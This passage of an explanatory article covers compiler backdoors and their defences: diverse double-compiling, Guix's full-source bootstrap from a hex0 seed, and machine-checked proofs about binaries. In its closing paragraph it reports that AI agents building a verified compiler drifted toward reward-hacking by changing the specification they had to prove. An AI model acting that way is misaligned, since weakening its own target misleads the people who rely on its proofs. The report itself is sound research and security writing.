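Reproducible builds have the same blind spot, as Malka and colleagues point out, because everyone who starts from the tampered seed gets the same payload. To find it, someone has to change the tools that the other builders keep the same. Reproducible builds still help, because without them a tester couldn't tell whether a difference came from the tools or from something like the time of day.

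### Compilers that don't build the same way twice

The trials show how easily a compiler can fail DDC's requirement of repeatable output. Tcc's output included two bytes of leftover memory, and GCC's included a directory name.

OCaml's bytecode compiler saves some tables in a format that depends on how OCaml arranges values in memory. Because `interp` arranges them differently, OCaml's own tools would have crashed when they read the resulting files. Courant and colleagues avoided this by interpreting the native compiler, whose output has a standard format, although `interp` then had to support more of the language, including objects. They advise language designers not to let a compiler's output format depend on how one particular implementation works.

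The developers of Steel Bank Common Lisp ran into many such problems when they tried to make their compiler come out the same whichever Lisp system built it. They were mainly looking for obscure bugs rather than attacks. According to Wheeler, the fixes included sorting the results of set operations, replacing a sorting routine that could leave equal items in any order, and no longer relying on the initial contents of arrays. None of these changes is difficult, but someone has to find each place that needs one.

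Poor records can be as much of an obstacle as the compiler itself. A Linux distribution may update its compiler several times while preparing a release without recompiling every package each time. Some packages then come from an intermediate compiler version that was never part of any release, and a tester who wants to reproduce them has to find out which one. Fedora also had a program that changed installed binaries to make them start faster, so testers had to copy the files before it ran. Wheeler removed another program, ccache, which saved time by reusing the results of earlier compilations and could have supplied output from the wrong compiler.

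Distributions have since put much more work into reproducible builds, which should make the regeneration check much easier than it was for Wheeler in 2009. But reproducible builds don't guarantee that a compiler will give the same output when a different compiler has built it, which DDC also needs.

### Languages with only one compiler

Many languages have only one complete compiler, or several that share most of their code. Wheeler responds that testers can write a simple second compiler for the purpose.

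Camlboot is good evidence for this, since checking a widely used language took only two months. It was this quick partly because OCaml's types don't affect what a program does when it runs, so `Interp` could leave out type checking, a large part of a normal OCaml compiler. Similarly, mrustc doesn't check Rust's rules for how long data stays valid, because those rules don't change the behaviour of a correct program. A language whose types help determine what a program does would take more work.

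Some compilers take much more work. Mrustc was about three years old when David Tolnay used it to build rustc from source in 2019. As of 2022, Courant and colleagues knew of no successful attempt for Haskell. The most elaborate attempt, by Ricardo Wurmus in 2017, got an old Haskell compiler running with the help of an interpreter written in C, but that compiler lacked many of the features that GHC, the main Haskell compiler, needed.

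A second compiler also needs maintenance. From version 4.08, OCaml used a parser generator written in OCaml, so Camlboot would have needed either an extra step or an upgrade to handle it. Wheeler recommends running DDC on every release before anyone uses it to compile other software. If that is too much work, he suggests testing some releases at unpredictable times, so an attacker can't plan around the tests.

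### How independent the second compiler is

Two compilers from different makers can still share an ancestor, and a backdoor in that ancestor could have reached both. For example, Clang and the tcc in Wheeler's trial both go back to GCC.

Wheeler thinks an attack through a shared ancestor would be difficult, because developers usually compile a new compiler with an old one only early in the project, when an attacker may not know it exists. The old compiler would have to give the new one a backdoor that could later recognise and alter A. Shared ancestry is therefore a smaller risk than using two versions of the same compiler, but still a good reason to look for a T with a separate history. Wheeler's arguments for icc concern its code and its maker, and don't rule out that Intel once compiled it with GCC.

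Testing T with DDC as well doesn't settle the matter, because that takes a third compiler, which needs testing too. The chain either goes round in a circle or ends with a compiler that the tester accepts for some other reason. Wheeler's reason is diversity, and he suggests several practical ways to increase it:

- **Other makers.** Besides using another organisation's compiler, the tester can write one privately and keep it secret until the test.
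- **Old compilers.** The tester should check old copies with more than one hash function, in case somebody has broken one of them. If the old compiler can't handle modern source, it can first build another compiler that can, and the whole chain then counts as T. For a recent GCC, an old C compiler might build GCC 4.7, which could then build the newer version.
- **Other processors.** If the hardware is no longer available, an emulator can imitate it. An attacker could tamper with the emulator too, but would have to anticipate the test, and the tester can write a new emulator after choosing which compiler to check.
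- **Other operating systems.** The machine should have no network connection and run nothing except the test, since another program might exploit a flaw in the operating system to interfere with the compilation.

Diverse double-compiling can be done on very slow hardware. Wheeler points to a computer that Gabriel Somlo built from a chip with configurable circuits. Its processor design is open, and it can rebuild its own software. In 2020 it ran at about 65 megahertz, a small fraction of an ordinary computer's speed, but waiting a few days for the test is acceptable.

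Testers have used little of this diversity so far. Wheeler ran both of his C trials on x86 computers with Fedora, and the Mes developers all used Linux. In 2005, Wheeler listed testing with a much older operating system and a different type of processor as future work. Testing a current GCC that way would provide far stronger evidence than any of the C trials described here.

Štikonas (2023), replying to Monperrus in the same discussion, questioned whether DDC is needed once T comes from a tiny seed that people can read. Štikonas argued that if T is trustworthy, so is the compiler it builds in the first step, and the second step is unnecessary. HW42 (2023) quotes a later message in which Štikonas partly accepted others' objections and agreed that the hardware and its firmware still had to be trusted.

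Štikonas's argument is sound for someone who only wants a clean compiler, but checking a binary that a distribution has already published still requires the second step. The two methods also work well together, because a tiny readable seed gives DDC a second compiler that doesn't depend on GCC or any other large binary. Most of the trials lacked such a compiler.

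## Building a whole system from a 357-byte program

Since April 2023, Guix has built its C compiler, and with it more than 22,000 packages, starting from a 357-byte program that people can check by hand. In *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, Janneke Nieuwenhuizen (2023) wrote that, as far as Guix's developers knew, nobody had managed this since Unix began.

### Shrinking the seed

Guix's old seed of about 250 megabytes contained GCC, the GNU assembler and linker, the C library, a shell and the usual small Unix tools. It also contained Guile, an interpreter for Scheme (a dialect of Lisp), which Guix uses to run its build instructions. GNU's *Stage0* compares a seed of this size to 250,000 pages full of numbers. The developers replaced most of it in three steps:

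| Year | Removed from the seed | Replacement | Seed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GCC, assembler, linker and C library (about 130 MB) | GNU Mes and its tools (about 10 MB) | 120–130 MB |
| 2020 | shell and small Unix tools | Gash and Gash-Utils, which Guile runs from source | about 60 MB |
| 2023 | GNU Mes and its tools (about 12 MB) | hex0 | 357 bytes, plus Guile (about 25 MB) |

According to *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018), the Guix developers began with the compiler, linker and C library because these matter most for trust. The second step replaced Bash, tar, sed and similar programs with Scheme programs, which Guile can run without compiling them first. Guix (2020) reported that Guile itself then made up 48 of the remaining 60 megabytes.

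At a Bitcoin conference in 2019, Carl Dong called connecting hex0 to Mes the "holy grail" of bootstrapping. In *wip-full-source-bootstrap*, Nieuwenhuizen (2021) announced a first version that could build a small test program. Guix merged the finished work more than two years later.

### Hex0

Jeremiah Orians wrote hex0 for a project called stage0. A pair of hexadecimal digits, from 00 to ff, can represent any byte. Hex0 reads these pairs from a text file, skips spaces and comments, and writes out the corresponding bytes.

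Here is part of an early version for 64-bit x86 processors, which GNU reproduces, with the comments put into plain English:

```
48 83 f8 30    # compare the character's code with 30
7c 6f          # if it is lower, this is not a digit
48 83 f8 3a    # compare the code with 3a
7c 5a          # if it is lower, go to the part for digits 0-9
```

In hexadecimal, the codes for the characters 0 to 9 run from 30 to 39. If the character is a 7, its code is 37, and the program jumps to these two lines:

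```
48 83 e8 30    # subtract 30
c3             # return the result
```

The result is the number 7. The rest of the program deals with the letters a to f, skips comments, joins two digits into a byte, and reads and writes files.

Hex0's own source is a file of this kind, so hex0 can rebuild itself:

```
./hex0-seed hex0_x86.hex0 hex0
```

This proves little on its own, since a tampered hex0 could also reproduce itself, as the toy compiler B did. But people can make the same binary without hex0. A Guix manual page also titled *The Full-Source Bootstrap* gives a one-line command that deletes the comments with sed and turns the digits into bytes with xxd, a common tool for viewing and editing binaries. A patient person could also do the conversion on paper.

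In a 2021 message, Orians wrote that he might be an "evil genius" who had tampered with the binaries, and suggested that people check by generating them from the source using any method they liked.

Guix's developers treat a 357-byte binary as source because it contains the same information as its hex0 text without the comments. Each pair of digits in hex0 stands for one byte. An ordinary compiler chooses among many possible instructions, so nobody can tell at a glance whether a compiled binary matches its source. A reader can check the comments in the hex0 text by looking up each instruction in the processor's manual.

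Each type of processor needs its own seed, because its instructions are different. Nieuwenhuizen (2022), in *The Full Source Bootstrap*, and Orians (2021), in *stage0-posix release*, give these sizes:

| Processor | Size of hex0 seed |
|---|---|
| Knight | 250 bytes |
| x86, 32-bit | 357 bytes |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | 392 bytes |
| x86, 64-bit | 431 bytes |
| ARM, 64-bit | 526 bytes |

Knight is a simple old computer design. Nieuwenhuizen (2022, *commencement*) explained in a review of the Guix patches that the goal of stage0 was to have a working Knight emulator, so that the first steps wouldn't depend on a kernel such as Linux.

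Programmers have since made the x86 seed smaller. Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2024) mention versions of 256 and 190 bytes, and StageX, another Linux distribution, starts from a 181-byte seed.

A second seed, a minimal shell called kaem, runs a list of commands from a file. It is optional, because any other shell could run the same commands, but the 2022 patches for Guix used it to start the chain. Kaem takes up 361 bytes on RISC-V. The figure of 357 bytes therefore leaves out this second binary, which people can check in the same way.

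### From hexadecimal digits to C

Each program in the chain compiles the source of the next, and each new program makes the following one easier to write. The main inconvenience of hex0 is that programmers have to calculate every jump themselves. If they insert an instruction, the distances change and they have to correct them by hand. The next three languages gradually remove this work, as one instruction shows. It leaves a loop when two numbers are equal:

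| Language | The instruction | What the language adds |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | `74 14` | nothing: the programmer counts the bytes to skip (14 in hexadecimal, or 20) |
| hex1 | `0F84 %b` | one-character labels for places in the program, from which hex1 calculates the distance |
| hex2 | `74 !loop_options_done` | labels of any length and more kinds of address |
| M0 | `je %loop_options_done` | names for instructions |

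M0 is a very simple assembly language. Its only keyword is `DEFINE`, which a programmer can use to say that `je` stands for the bytes `0F84`. (`74` is the short form of the same jump, and `0F84` is the long form.) Hex0 builds hex1, hex1 builds hex2, and hex2 builds M0. Another small program, catm, joins files so that several programs can share the same piece of source.

M0 is convenient enough for writing a compiler. The next program, cc_x86, is written in M0 assembly and compiles part of the C language. In *A major milestone in bootstrapping*, Orians (2018) announced an early version that could already handle structures, unions and pointers to functions. The chain uses cc_x86 only to compile M2-Planet.

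M2-Planet is another C compiler, written using only the features that cc_x86 supports. It accepts more of C than cc_x86 does and can produce code for x86, ARM and RISC-V. Programmers have to rewrite almost everything that comes before M2-Planet in the chain for each new type of processor. Orians reported that Andrius Štikonas spent four months on the RISC-V version, writing dozens of pieces in assembly and working out their hexadecimal codes by hand.

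M2-Planet then compiles better versions of the earlier tools. These include an assembler called M1 that replaces M0, a new hex2 that works as a linker, and a more capable kaem. All are written in C, so readers no longer need to know machine code.

### From GNU Mes to modern GCC

The next link, GNU Mes, consists of a Scheme interpreter written in about 5,000 lines of simple C and MesCC, a C compiler written in Scheme. The interpreter can run MesCC, which can in turn compile the interpreter. This is a small version of the circular dependency in self-hosting compilers. Until 2023, Guix started from a prebuilt Mes binary, but it no longer needs one because M2-Planet can compile the interpreter from source.

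MesCC isn't powerful enough to compile GCC, so it first compiles the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), which Wheeler used in his first trial. Guix's developers had hoped to use GCC 1.42 for this step, but it had 100,000 lines and needed Bison, a program that generates parsers. They considered three other small compilers before settling on tcc, which has 25,000 lines and can compile GCC 4.7.4. MesCC originally took five hours to compile tcc, but within about half a year the developers had cut this to eight minutes. They also had to adapt tcc, and by 2023 their version had 31 patches.

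Guix uses tcc to build old versions of the tools that GCC needs, including gzip, make, patch, the linker and the C library, and then builds GCC 2.95.3. This version is too old to compile the latest GCC, so Guix builds several intermediate versions first. The 2019 chain went from GCC 2.95.3 to 4.7.4, which supplied the C++ compiler that later releases need, and then to 4.9.4. From there, Guix builds the current toolchain in the traditional way.

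### How this answers the trusting-trust attack

Let X₀ be the hex0 binary, and S₁, S₂ and so on the source code of the later programs. The chain is then:

```
X₁ = X₀(S₁)
X₂ = X₁(S₂)
X₃ = X₂(S₃)
```

The chain continues this way up to modern GCC. If X₀ translates S₁ accurately, X₁ does what S₁ specifies. If S₁ specifies an accurate translator, X₁ also translates S₂ accurately, and the same argument applies at every later step. The behaviour of the final compiler therefore depends on X₀, on source code that people can read, and on the system that runs the build.

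A trusting-trust attack needs a binary that does something its source doesn't specify. Compiler B could infect its successor because people used B to compile the clean source. In this chain, the only compiler or assembler people start with is hex0, and every one of its bytes appears in a text they can read. A backdoor would have to be visible either in those bytes or in the source of a later program.

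Hex0 also gives people a reason to trust the first binary when no older compiler built it, because hex0 is small enough for them to check directly. Wheeler's third proof does not provide such a reason.

The attack that Malka and colleagues built on NixOS also couldn't start from this seed, because the seed contains no copy of strip. Guix doesn't strip the first Mes binaries, since it hasn't built strip at that stage.

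Nieuwenhuizen argues that the attack is only a symptom of a missing or incomplete bootstrap. This is largely right about backdoors that exist only in binaries. But an attacker could still put a backdoor in the source of an intermediate compiler, such as a patched tcc, and that compiler could pass it on to everything after it. To rule out such a "pop-up" attack, people have to check the source of every program in the bootstrap chain, not just the latest version of GCC.

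### Combining the bootstrap with diverse double-compiling

DDC tests an existing compiler binary, while a full-source bootstrap builds a new one and leaves the old one untested. But the bootstrap's output doesn't have to match another binary byte for byte, so the small differences that spoiled many DDC trials don't stop it from working.

The bootstrap also takes so long that few people will run it before they install an operating system. Jansen (2025), in *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, built a complete NixOS system this way in a virtual machine with 12 processor cores. Three successful runs took between 17 hours 3 minutes and 17 hours 43 minutes.

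One trusted tester can use the bootstrapped compiler as the second compiler in DDC to check a distribution's published GCC for everyone else. Reproducible builds can similarly spread the work. Jansen suggests that users could skip the first part of the bootstrap, which builds a minimal Linux system with the package manager, if independent builders all produced the same installer.

Testers can also compare results within the chain. Orians says every supported type of processor can be used to verify the others. For example, a tester could build the x86 versions of the early tools on a RISC-V computer and compare them with the ones built on x86. To escape detection, an attacker would have to tamper with both systems in matching ways. The Mes test across three distributions was a similar comparison a little further up the chain.

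### The programs that run the build

Guix still needs a 25-megabyte Guile binary to run the bootstrap. Guile reads the build instructions, unpacks the source archives and runs the shell that starts each program. Nieuwenhuizen calls it a "driver" and argued in 2021 that it isn't a seed, because nothing in the finished system comes from it and any other driver could take its place.

This is a fair distinction, but a tampered copy of Guile could still change source code while unpacking it or alter a new compiler after the build, as a tampered tar or strip could. It would have to recognise the right files, and nobody has demonstrated such an attack on Guix. Still, a 25-megabyte binary has far more room for a backdoor than hex0 does.

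The driver can be replaced, which is useful mainly because it makes a test possible. If two unrelated drivers run the same chain and the resulting files match, a backdoor in only one of them can't have changed those files. Several other projects already run the early part of the chain without Guile, so this comparison looks practical.

The developers have also tried to rely less on Guile. In 2023, Nieuwenhuizen and Timothy Sample were working on running the Gash shell with Mes instead of Guile. Even if they succeeded, they would still need Guile to unpack archives and run Guix itself.

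Similar programs remain in other versions of the chain. Zakaria (2026), in *A C++ toolchain from 357 bytes, in Bazel*, adapted the chain to the build tool Bazel and added an automatic check that fails if the build runs any outside program except hex0 and the Bash shell. Bash is an exception because Bazel runs some commands through a shell already on the computer, and Zakaria found no way to supply one from the chain.

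### The kernel

All of these programs normally run on Linux, and a tampered kernel could change any file as a program reads or writes it. The live-bootstrap project therefore builds the kernel from source too. *live-bootstrap* (Štikonas, Dersey and fosslinux, 2021) describes the goal as a usable Linux system made only from source that people can check and, as far as possible, source that people wrote.

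In its most thorough mode, the computer starts from a disk that has no operating system on it:

1. The computer's firmware loads the first 512 bytes of the disk. These hold a small program called builder-hex0, along with padding and a table that describes the disk.
2. This program compiles a tiny kernel from hex0 source and starts it.
3. The tiny kernel runs the chain from hex0 to Mes and tcc.
4. Tcc compiles Fiwix, a small kernel that imitates an old version of Linux, and the computer switches to it.
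5. Under Fiwix, the chain reaches GCC, which compiles Linux. The computer then switches to Linux and finishes the build.

The first kernel can be tiny because it does little. According to a developer in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026), it has no real support for running several programs at once. Until Linux starts, the display is the only hardware available and everything else happens in memory. In an early trial, Fiwix kept rebooting for no known reason, so Rick Masters, who wrote builder-hex0, had to run the trial in several phases.

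Live-bootstrap still depends on another computer to write the seed and source code to the disk. Štikonas and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. Software on that computer could alter the files, although preparing the disk on two unrelated systems and comparing the contents would make any alteration much harder to hide.

Jansen used live-bootstrap for the first part of the NixOS build and ran it successfully in a virtual machine and on an old ThinkPad laptop. The virtual machine is more convenient, but the tester also has to trust the operating system underneath, in this case Fedora.

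### Firmware and processors

Firmware runs before any program on the disk, so neither a readable seed nor any other software in the bootstrap can protect against malicious firmware, which could interfere without changing any file in advance. Jansen considers this a more realistic danger than tampering while somebody prepares the disk.

Live-bootstrap also needs the older way of starting a PC, which some newer machines no longer support. Štikonas has adapted the early part of the chain to UEFI, the newer standard. This version runs directly on the firmware, with no operating system, and builds the tools up to a C compiler. The early steps no longer need a kernel, but they leave even more work to the firmware.

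In *Practicalities*, a reader comment in a discussion of live-bootstrap on the news site LWN, anton (2024) suggested coreboot, a free replacement for a computer's usual firmware. Coreboot works only on some hardware, and somebody would have to compile it with tools they trust. The bootstrap could supply those tools, but it would first have to run on a computer with some other firmware.

The processor comes next, including its microcode, the lowest level of instructions inside it. Thompson had mentioned microcode as a possible target. Hex0's source specifies which instructions the processor should carry out, but only the processor determines what those instructions actually do.

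To attack the bootstrap, the firmware or processor would have to recognize a compiler among the many programs in the chain, from its instructions or data alone, and change it without causing a crash. This is difficult, so such an attack is unlikely, but malicious firmware could still attack the finished system directly. The best available test of whether the hardware has interfered with the build is to run the chain on processors from different makers and compare the results.

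### Reading the source

A full-source bootstrap replaces a huge, unreadable binary with source code, but someone still has to read a large amount of it. The earliest programs in the chain are short, and Mes and tcc are still manageable, but GCC 1.42 already had 100,000 lines. Live-bootstrap's documentation lists about ninety steps before Linux starts.

Much of this source is old. Guix's 2020 chain used a version of sed from 1993, because newer versions were harder to build. But the patches that make old releases work in the chain are new, and readers have to check those too.

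Old source can also be hard to find. During Jansen's work, some download links no longer worked, and some files had changed because websites generated them on request. A stored hash can reveal such a change but can't restore the original file. Jansen had to get the missing files from the NixOS project's cache.

Programs generate some of the files in source archives. Many packages include a `configure` script, generated by Autoconf, that adapts the build to the user's computer, and some include parsers generated by Bison. Few people read these files, and an attacker can change them without changing the source they are supposed to come from, as the xz attacker did in the release archives.

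Štikonas and colleagues criticise Guix for accepting files like these in many of its packages. Live-bootstrap deletes and regenerates them, which makes its chain much longer because it has to build five versions of Perl, nine of Autoconf and eight of the related tool Automake. Bison's own parser is normally generated by Bison, so live-bootstrap first builds Bison with a hand-written parser.

The bootstrap doesn't ensure that anyone reads all this. One project, *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap*, makes the reading easier by publishing a diagram of every step up to the first version of tcc, along with the source and result of each. After that, the programs to read are much larger. A backdoor hidden in the source of GCC would survive the bootstrap, and it would also pass DDC.

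### Languages without a path from source

A full-source bootstrap for C doesn't automatically cover other languages. Some compilers can be built only with a recent version of themselves. If a distribution downloads a binary of that version, it again depends on a large unread seed.

Jansen's NixOS system still had this problem because even a basic configuration needed the Rust compiler, which NixOS built with binaries from the Rust project. John Hodge's mrustc makes it possible to avoid those binaries, but a distribution has to add every intermediate version of the compiler to its build. Courant and colleagues knew of no complete bootstrap path for Haskell in 2022.

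Other languages have since gained full-source bootstraps. In December 2024, Guix's *Bootstrapping* blog announced a fully bootstrapped version of Mono, a free implementation of Microsoft's .NET. According to DesdeLinux's *GNU Guix 1.5 arrives with support for RISC-V, GNU Hurd, and more*, Guix 1.5 includes full-source bootstraps for Mono and the programming language Zig.

Even the basic C tools are becoming harder to bootstrap. GCC needs C++, and the GNU C library has needed Python since 2018. Even a file format can be an obstacle. For several years, sed's developers published new releases only as xz archives, but xz needs a fairly recent GCC, which is difficult to build without sed. When Guix's developers pointed this out, sed's maintainer and a maintainer of the GNU Core Utilities agreed to publish gzip archives again, starting in 2020.

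### Adoption by 2026

Guix's manual lists the full-source bootstrap for 32-bit and 64-bit x86, and describes versions for ARM and the Hurd, GNU's kernel, as work in progress. Guix 1.5 added experimental support for RISC-V and the Hurd, but a distribution can run on a platform long before anyone can bootstrap it there from source.

Stage0 already supports 64-bit ARM and 32-bit and 64-bit RISC-V, as Orians announced in *stage0-posix + M2-Planet release*, so the lowest links in the chain aren't what is delaying support for other processors. In March 2025, Štikonas published a further release, *stage0-posix 1.8.0*, with many improvements to M2-Planet.

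GCC 2.95.3 doesn't support RISC-V. GCC's developers added support in version 7, but by then building GCC required a C++ compiler. Ekaitz Zarraga therefore added RISC-V support to the older GCC 4.6.5 and to the patched tcc. Guix's developers improved MesCC so that it could build GCC 4.6.5.

Nixpkgs, the package collection behind NixOS, has adopted the method too. In a forum thread about Jansen's thesis, *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, a user announced that the developers had just merged a full-source bootstrap, separate from Jansen's, into the main collection. It works on 32-bit and 64-bit x86, with early experiments on ARM and RISC-V. It doesn't start from a bare disk as live-bootstrap does, partly because the developers want to support more than x86. Once a NixOS release uses it, attackers will no longer be able to start with a tampered copy of `strip` in the seed on those systems.

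*bootstrapping journey* reports that StageX builds its whole toolchain from its 181-byte seed in four stages, with no prebuilt binaries in between. Debian has focused on reproducible packages instead. Its May 2026 rule makes a compromised builder easier to detect but doesn't require Debian to start from a smaller seed.

Zakaria's version for Bazel continues from GCC 10.4 to Clang 22, a current compiler. Zakaria stopped work on an earlier attempt, partly because other Bazel users seemed content with ready-made toolchains, but finished it in 2026 with the help of a large language model. Zakaria tested the new toolchain by compiling two widely used C++ libraries, unmodified, and all 236 tests that were run passed.

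## Proving that machine code matches its source

DDC and the full-source bootstrap both provide evidence that a compiler's binary does what its source specifies. A mathematical proof could go further and cover the binary's behaviour on every input. Researchers write such proofs with a proof assistant, a program that helps them build a proof and checks every step. But most proofs about compilers concern the source, so they don't rule out a trusting-trust attack, which leaves the source clean.

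### A correct source and a Trojan binary

In slides for a workshop on the theorem prover ACL2, Goerigk (2000) divided the work of building a trustworthy compiler into three steps:

1. Specify how the compiler should translate programs, and prove that the translation preserves their meaning.
2. Write the compiler in a high-level language, and prove that its source follows the specification.
3. Produce the compiler's binary, and prove that the binary is correct too.

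Goerigk could cite work on the source from 1981 onwards. For the binary he found "virtually nothing, only demands".

Developers usually skip the proof about the binary and rely on rebuilding the compiler with itself, as GCC's build does. Goerigk's *Compiler Verification Revisited* proves that rebuilding isn't enough, using the correct and Trojan Lisp compilers on which Wheeler later tried DDC. Goerigk wrote a simulator in ACL2 for the simple machine that runs the compilers' output. Because ACL2 can both run programs and prove theorems about them, he could run a compiler's machine code and prove what it would do. Würthinger (2006), in *Formal Compiler Verification with ACL2*, covers the same case, starting with a proof that the compiler's source is correct.

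Let S be the correct compiler's proved source and B the Trojan binary, which reproduces itself from S. The usual argument is then:

1. S describes a correct compiler.
2. Compiling S gives B.
3. Therefore B is a correct compiler.

The first two statements are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. It also requires that the compiler that translated S preserved its meaning, and that compiler was B, so the argument assumes that B is correct in order to show that B is correct. A more careful proof about S wouldn't help, since there is nothing wrong with S. Goerigk's remedy was to check the compiler's machine code against its source, and he looked for ways to reduce how much of it people would have to inspect.

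### CompCert's proof and CompCert's binary

CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, is the best-known verified compiler. According to Monniaux and Boulmé's *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), its theorem is that if CompCert successfully compiles a C program, and the program never does anything that C leaves undefined, the resulting assembly code behaves as the C code specifies. The original proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

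The theorem is about CompCert as a program in Rocq's own language. To get a binary, developers first run Rocq's extractor, which removes the proofs and translates the rest into OCaml. They then add some handwritten OCaml code and compile everything with the ordinary OCaml compiler. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists parts of the handwritten code that users have to trust. One part turns ordinary C into the slightly simpler language that the proof covers, and another expands certain shorthand instructions at the end.

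A tampered OCaml compiler could recognise CompCert and add a backdoor to its binary while the Rocq proof remained valid. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) also notes that all of CompCert's guarantees depend on an uncompromised binary. Rocq is also written in OCaml, so one tampered compiler could affect both CompCert and the program that checks its proof. The DDC test of OCaml by Courant and colleagues is therefore useful to CompCert's users too, at least for the version it covered.

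The developers of TELEPERM XS, a control system for nuclear power plants, use CompCert to compile safety software. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) notes that Rocq rechecks the proof every time somebody builds CompCert from source. This would catch a change to the source that made the proof invalid, but not a backdoor that the OCaml compiler added afterwards. The check also doesn't cover the ordinary linker that handles the finished code. In tests with randomly generated C programs, researchers found accidental bugs in CompCert at a rate orders of magnitude below that of ordinary compilers.

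### Compiling CakeML inside a proof assistant

CakeML is a compiler for a language in the same family as OCaml. Its developers closed the gap by having a proof assistant, HOL4, compile the compiler. They defined the compiler in HOL4 as a mathematical function, `compile`. If S is the compiler's source in the CakeML language and M is a particular sequence of bytes, their argument rests on three theorems:

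```
for every program P, compile(P) behaves as P specifies
S computes the function compile
compile(S) = M
```

HOL4 proves the last theorem by working out `compile(S)` one logical step at a time. The first and last theorems together imply that M behaves as S specifies, and the second then implies that M is a correct compiler.

Goerigk's Trojan cannot undermine this argument, because no compiler's binary translated S. *The verified CakeML compiler backend* describes the result as a compiler that people can use inside and outside the logic, and that generates code for five kinds of processor. Outside the logic, M is an ordinary compiler that reads text files and runs at normal speed. It can also compile later versions of itself safely, since the first theorem covers every program.

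### Checking GCC's output for seL4

Most existing software is in languages that CakeML can't compile. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, wrote it in C and compiled it with GCC. Proving that the C code met its specification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The proof assumed that GCC translated the code correctly.

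Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein removed that assumption in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013). Translation validation means checking one particular compilation instead of proving the compiler correct for all programs. For each function in the kernel, the check works like this:

1. A tool in HOL4 turns the function's machine code into a mathematical description of what it does. It uses a detailed model of the ARM processor and proves that the description is accurate.
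2. Another tool turns the function's C code into a description of the same form, based on the C semantics that the seL4 proof used.
3. Automatic solvers try to prove that the machine code does what the C code specifies.

If GCC had added a master password to one of these functions, the descriptions would differ and the last step would fail. DDC needs a second compiler because it compares bytes. This check compares behaviour, so GCC can use any instructions that do what the source specifies.

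No method can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so a check like this sometimes fails even when the machine code matches its source. It succeeded for every function covered by the earlier proof when GCC used modest optimisation, and for most of them at the next optimisation level. Like the earlier proof, it left out the kernel's assembly routines.

The result covers one binary, so each new build needs another check. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, completed a proof that seL4 on 64-bit ARM processors prevents programs from obtaining information without permission. That proof covers the kernel's implementation code, and linking it to a compiled kernel takes a separate step.

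### Cheaper proofs about binaries

Researchers can also prove directly that a binary has the properties they want, without using its source. This used to take too much work for most software, because one line of C can become many machine instructions. In 2026, language models began doing much of this work.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a teaching version of a Unix kernel, with help from Claude, Anthropic's language model. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions. The proof took 102 days and about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, roughly 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4. Rocq checks the proof, so nobody has to read it. The two researchers still had to design the overall approach, and they wrote prompts totaling about three times the length of their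 paper.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem is about the exact bytes of the kernel and its starting disk. It implies that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few specified errors. They don't have to trust GCC or the linker, because a backdoor that broke the theorem would have made the proof impossible, whichever tool inserted it. But the theorem doesn't cover information leaks between processes, so it might not exclude a backdoor that only leaked data.

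The project in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covered far more software but proved much less about it. Anthropic and the company Theorem started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library unusual input to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs for 239 such tests across 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. The proofs establish that the compiled test program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq.

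These proofs are about binaries, so if a compiler bug had made one of the programs crash, Claude couldn't have proved the theorem. But the proofs don't show that the binaries match their source. A login program with a master password doesn't crash, and a library with a similar backdoor could satisfy the same kind of theorem.

The proofs cover RISC-V versions of the programs, but most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different C library. A tampered compiler could leave the RISC-V version clean and alter the others. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a project, begun in mid-September 2026, to prove properties of x86 binaries. The usual Linux C library, glibc, makes this much harder. Its string-comparison routine has 316 instructions on the test machine, compared with 14 for the simpler library and processor that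 Anthropic used. By the end of October, the project had a proof that follows an x86 program from start to exit, assuming it runs on one specific processor model.

A stronger theorem rules out more backdoors. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove that the machine code of Signal's messaging library keeps its security guarantees, including the secrecy of the initial exchange of keys. If a compiler had made the library leak those keys, the theorem would have been false. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people still have to trust. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the difficult part is now deciding what to prove and how to model the system.

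### A verified compiler written by AI

AI agents have also written a verified compiler and its proof. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* presents Solidus, a planned compiler for Solidity, the main language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Its finished half translates Yul, an intermediate language, into the bytecode that Ethereum runs. Agents spent more than 1,700 hours on the project, at a cost of about $150,000, and no human wrote or read any of the code. The agents proved in Lean, another proof assistant, that the compiled program gives the same outputs as the Yul program for every input, apart from details such as running costs.

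People still had to judge which changes to the specification were acceptable, because the agents kept needing to change the statement they were proving. Paradigm found that leaving these judgements to the agents tended to produce "drift or reward-hacking", meaning that the agents moved towards a statement that was easier to prove. Paradigm calls the project "pre-alpha" and expects people to find gaps in the specification.

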